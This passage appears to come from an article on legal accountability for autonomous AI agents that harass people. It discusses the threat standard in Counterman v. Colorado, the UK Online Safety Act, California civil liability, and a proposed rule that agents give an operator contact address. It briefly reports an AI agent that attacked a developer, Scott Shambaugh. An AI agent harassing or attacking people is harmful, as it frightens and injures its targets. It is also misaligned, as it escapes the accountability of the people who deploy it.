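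In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer, making new accounts when she blocked him repeatedly. She became frightened and cancelled some of her performances. The court ruled that to convict someone for making threats, prosecutors must show at least recklessness, meaning that the sender was aware others could regard his messages as threatening violence and sent them anyway. An operator who never reads what his agent writes could claim that he lacked this awareness, so leaving more of the writing to software may make him harder to convict.

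Under the Online Safety Act, a platform judging whether a bot's post is illegal must consider the intentions of whoever can be assumed to control the bot. The platform can therefore remove the post without knowing who that is, but a criminal case requires an actual defendant. In California, people who develop or use AI can no longer defend themselves in civil cases by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A target who sues must still find the operator and prove the rest of her case.

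Finding the operator may be the hardest part. Scott Shambaugh learned more about the agent that attacked him only because its operator came forward. Otherwise, he might have needed records from the code-hosting site, the blog's host and the company behind the model. With an open-weight model, the only record of the agent's instructions may be on the operator's computer, where the operator can delete it.

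The developer is easier to find but often a less suitable defendant, especially if the model is open-weight. Holding a company responsible would be more reasonable if it runs the model itself and ignores repeated reports that a customer is using it to threaten someone.

A law could apply the same principle to operators by requiring any agent that contacts strangers to give a working address for the person who runs it. Once a target had reported abuse to that address, an operator who let the agent continue could no longer claim ignorance. Harassers would ignore the rule or give false addresses, but platforms could remove an agent for that alone, without proving intent.
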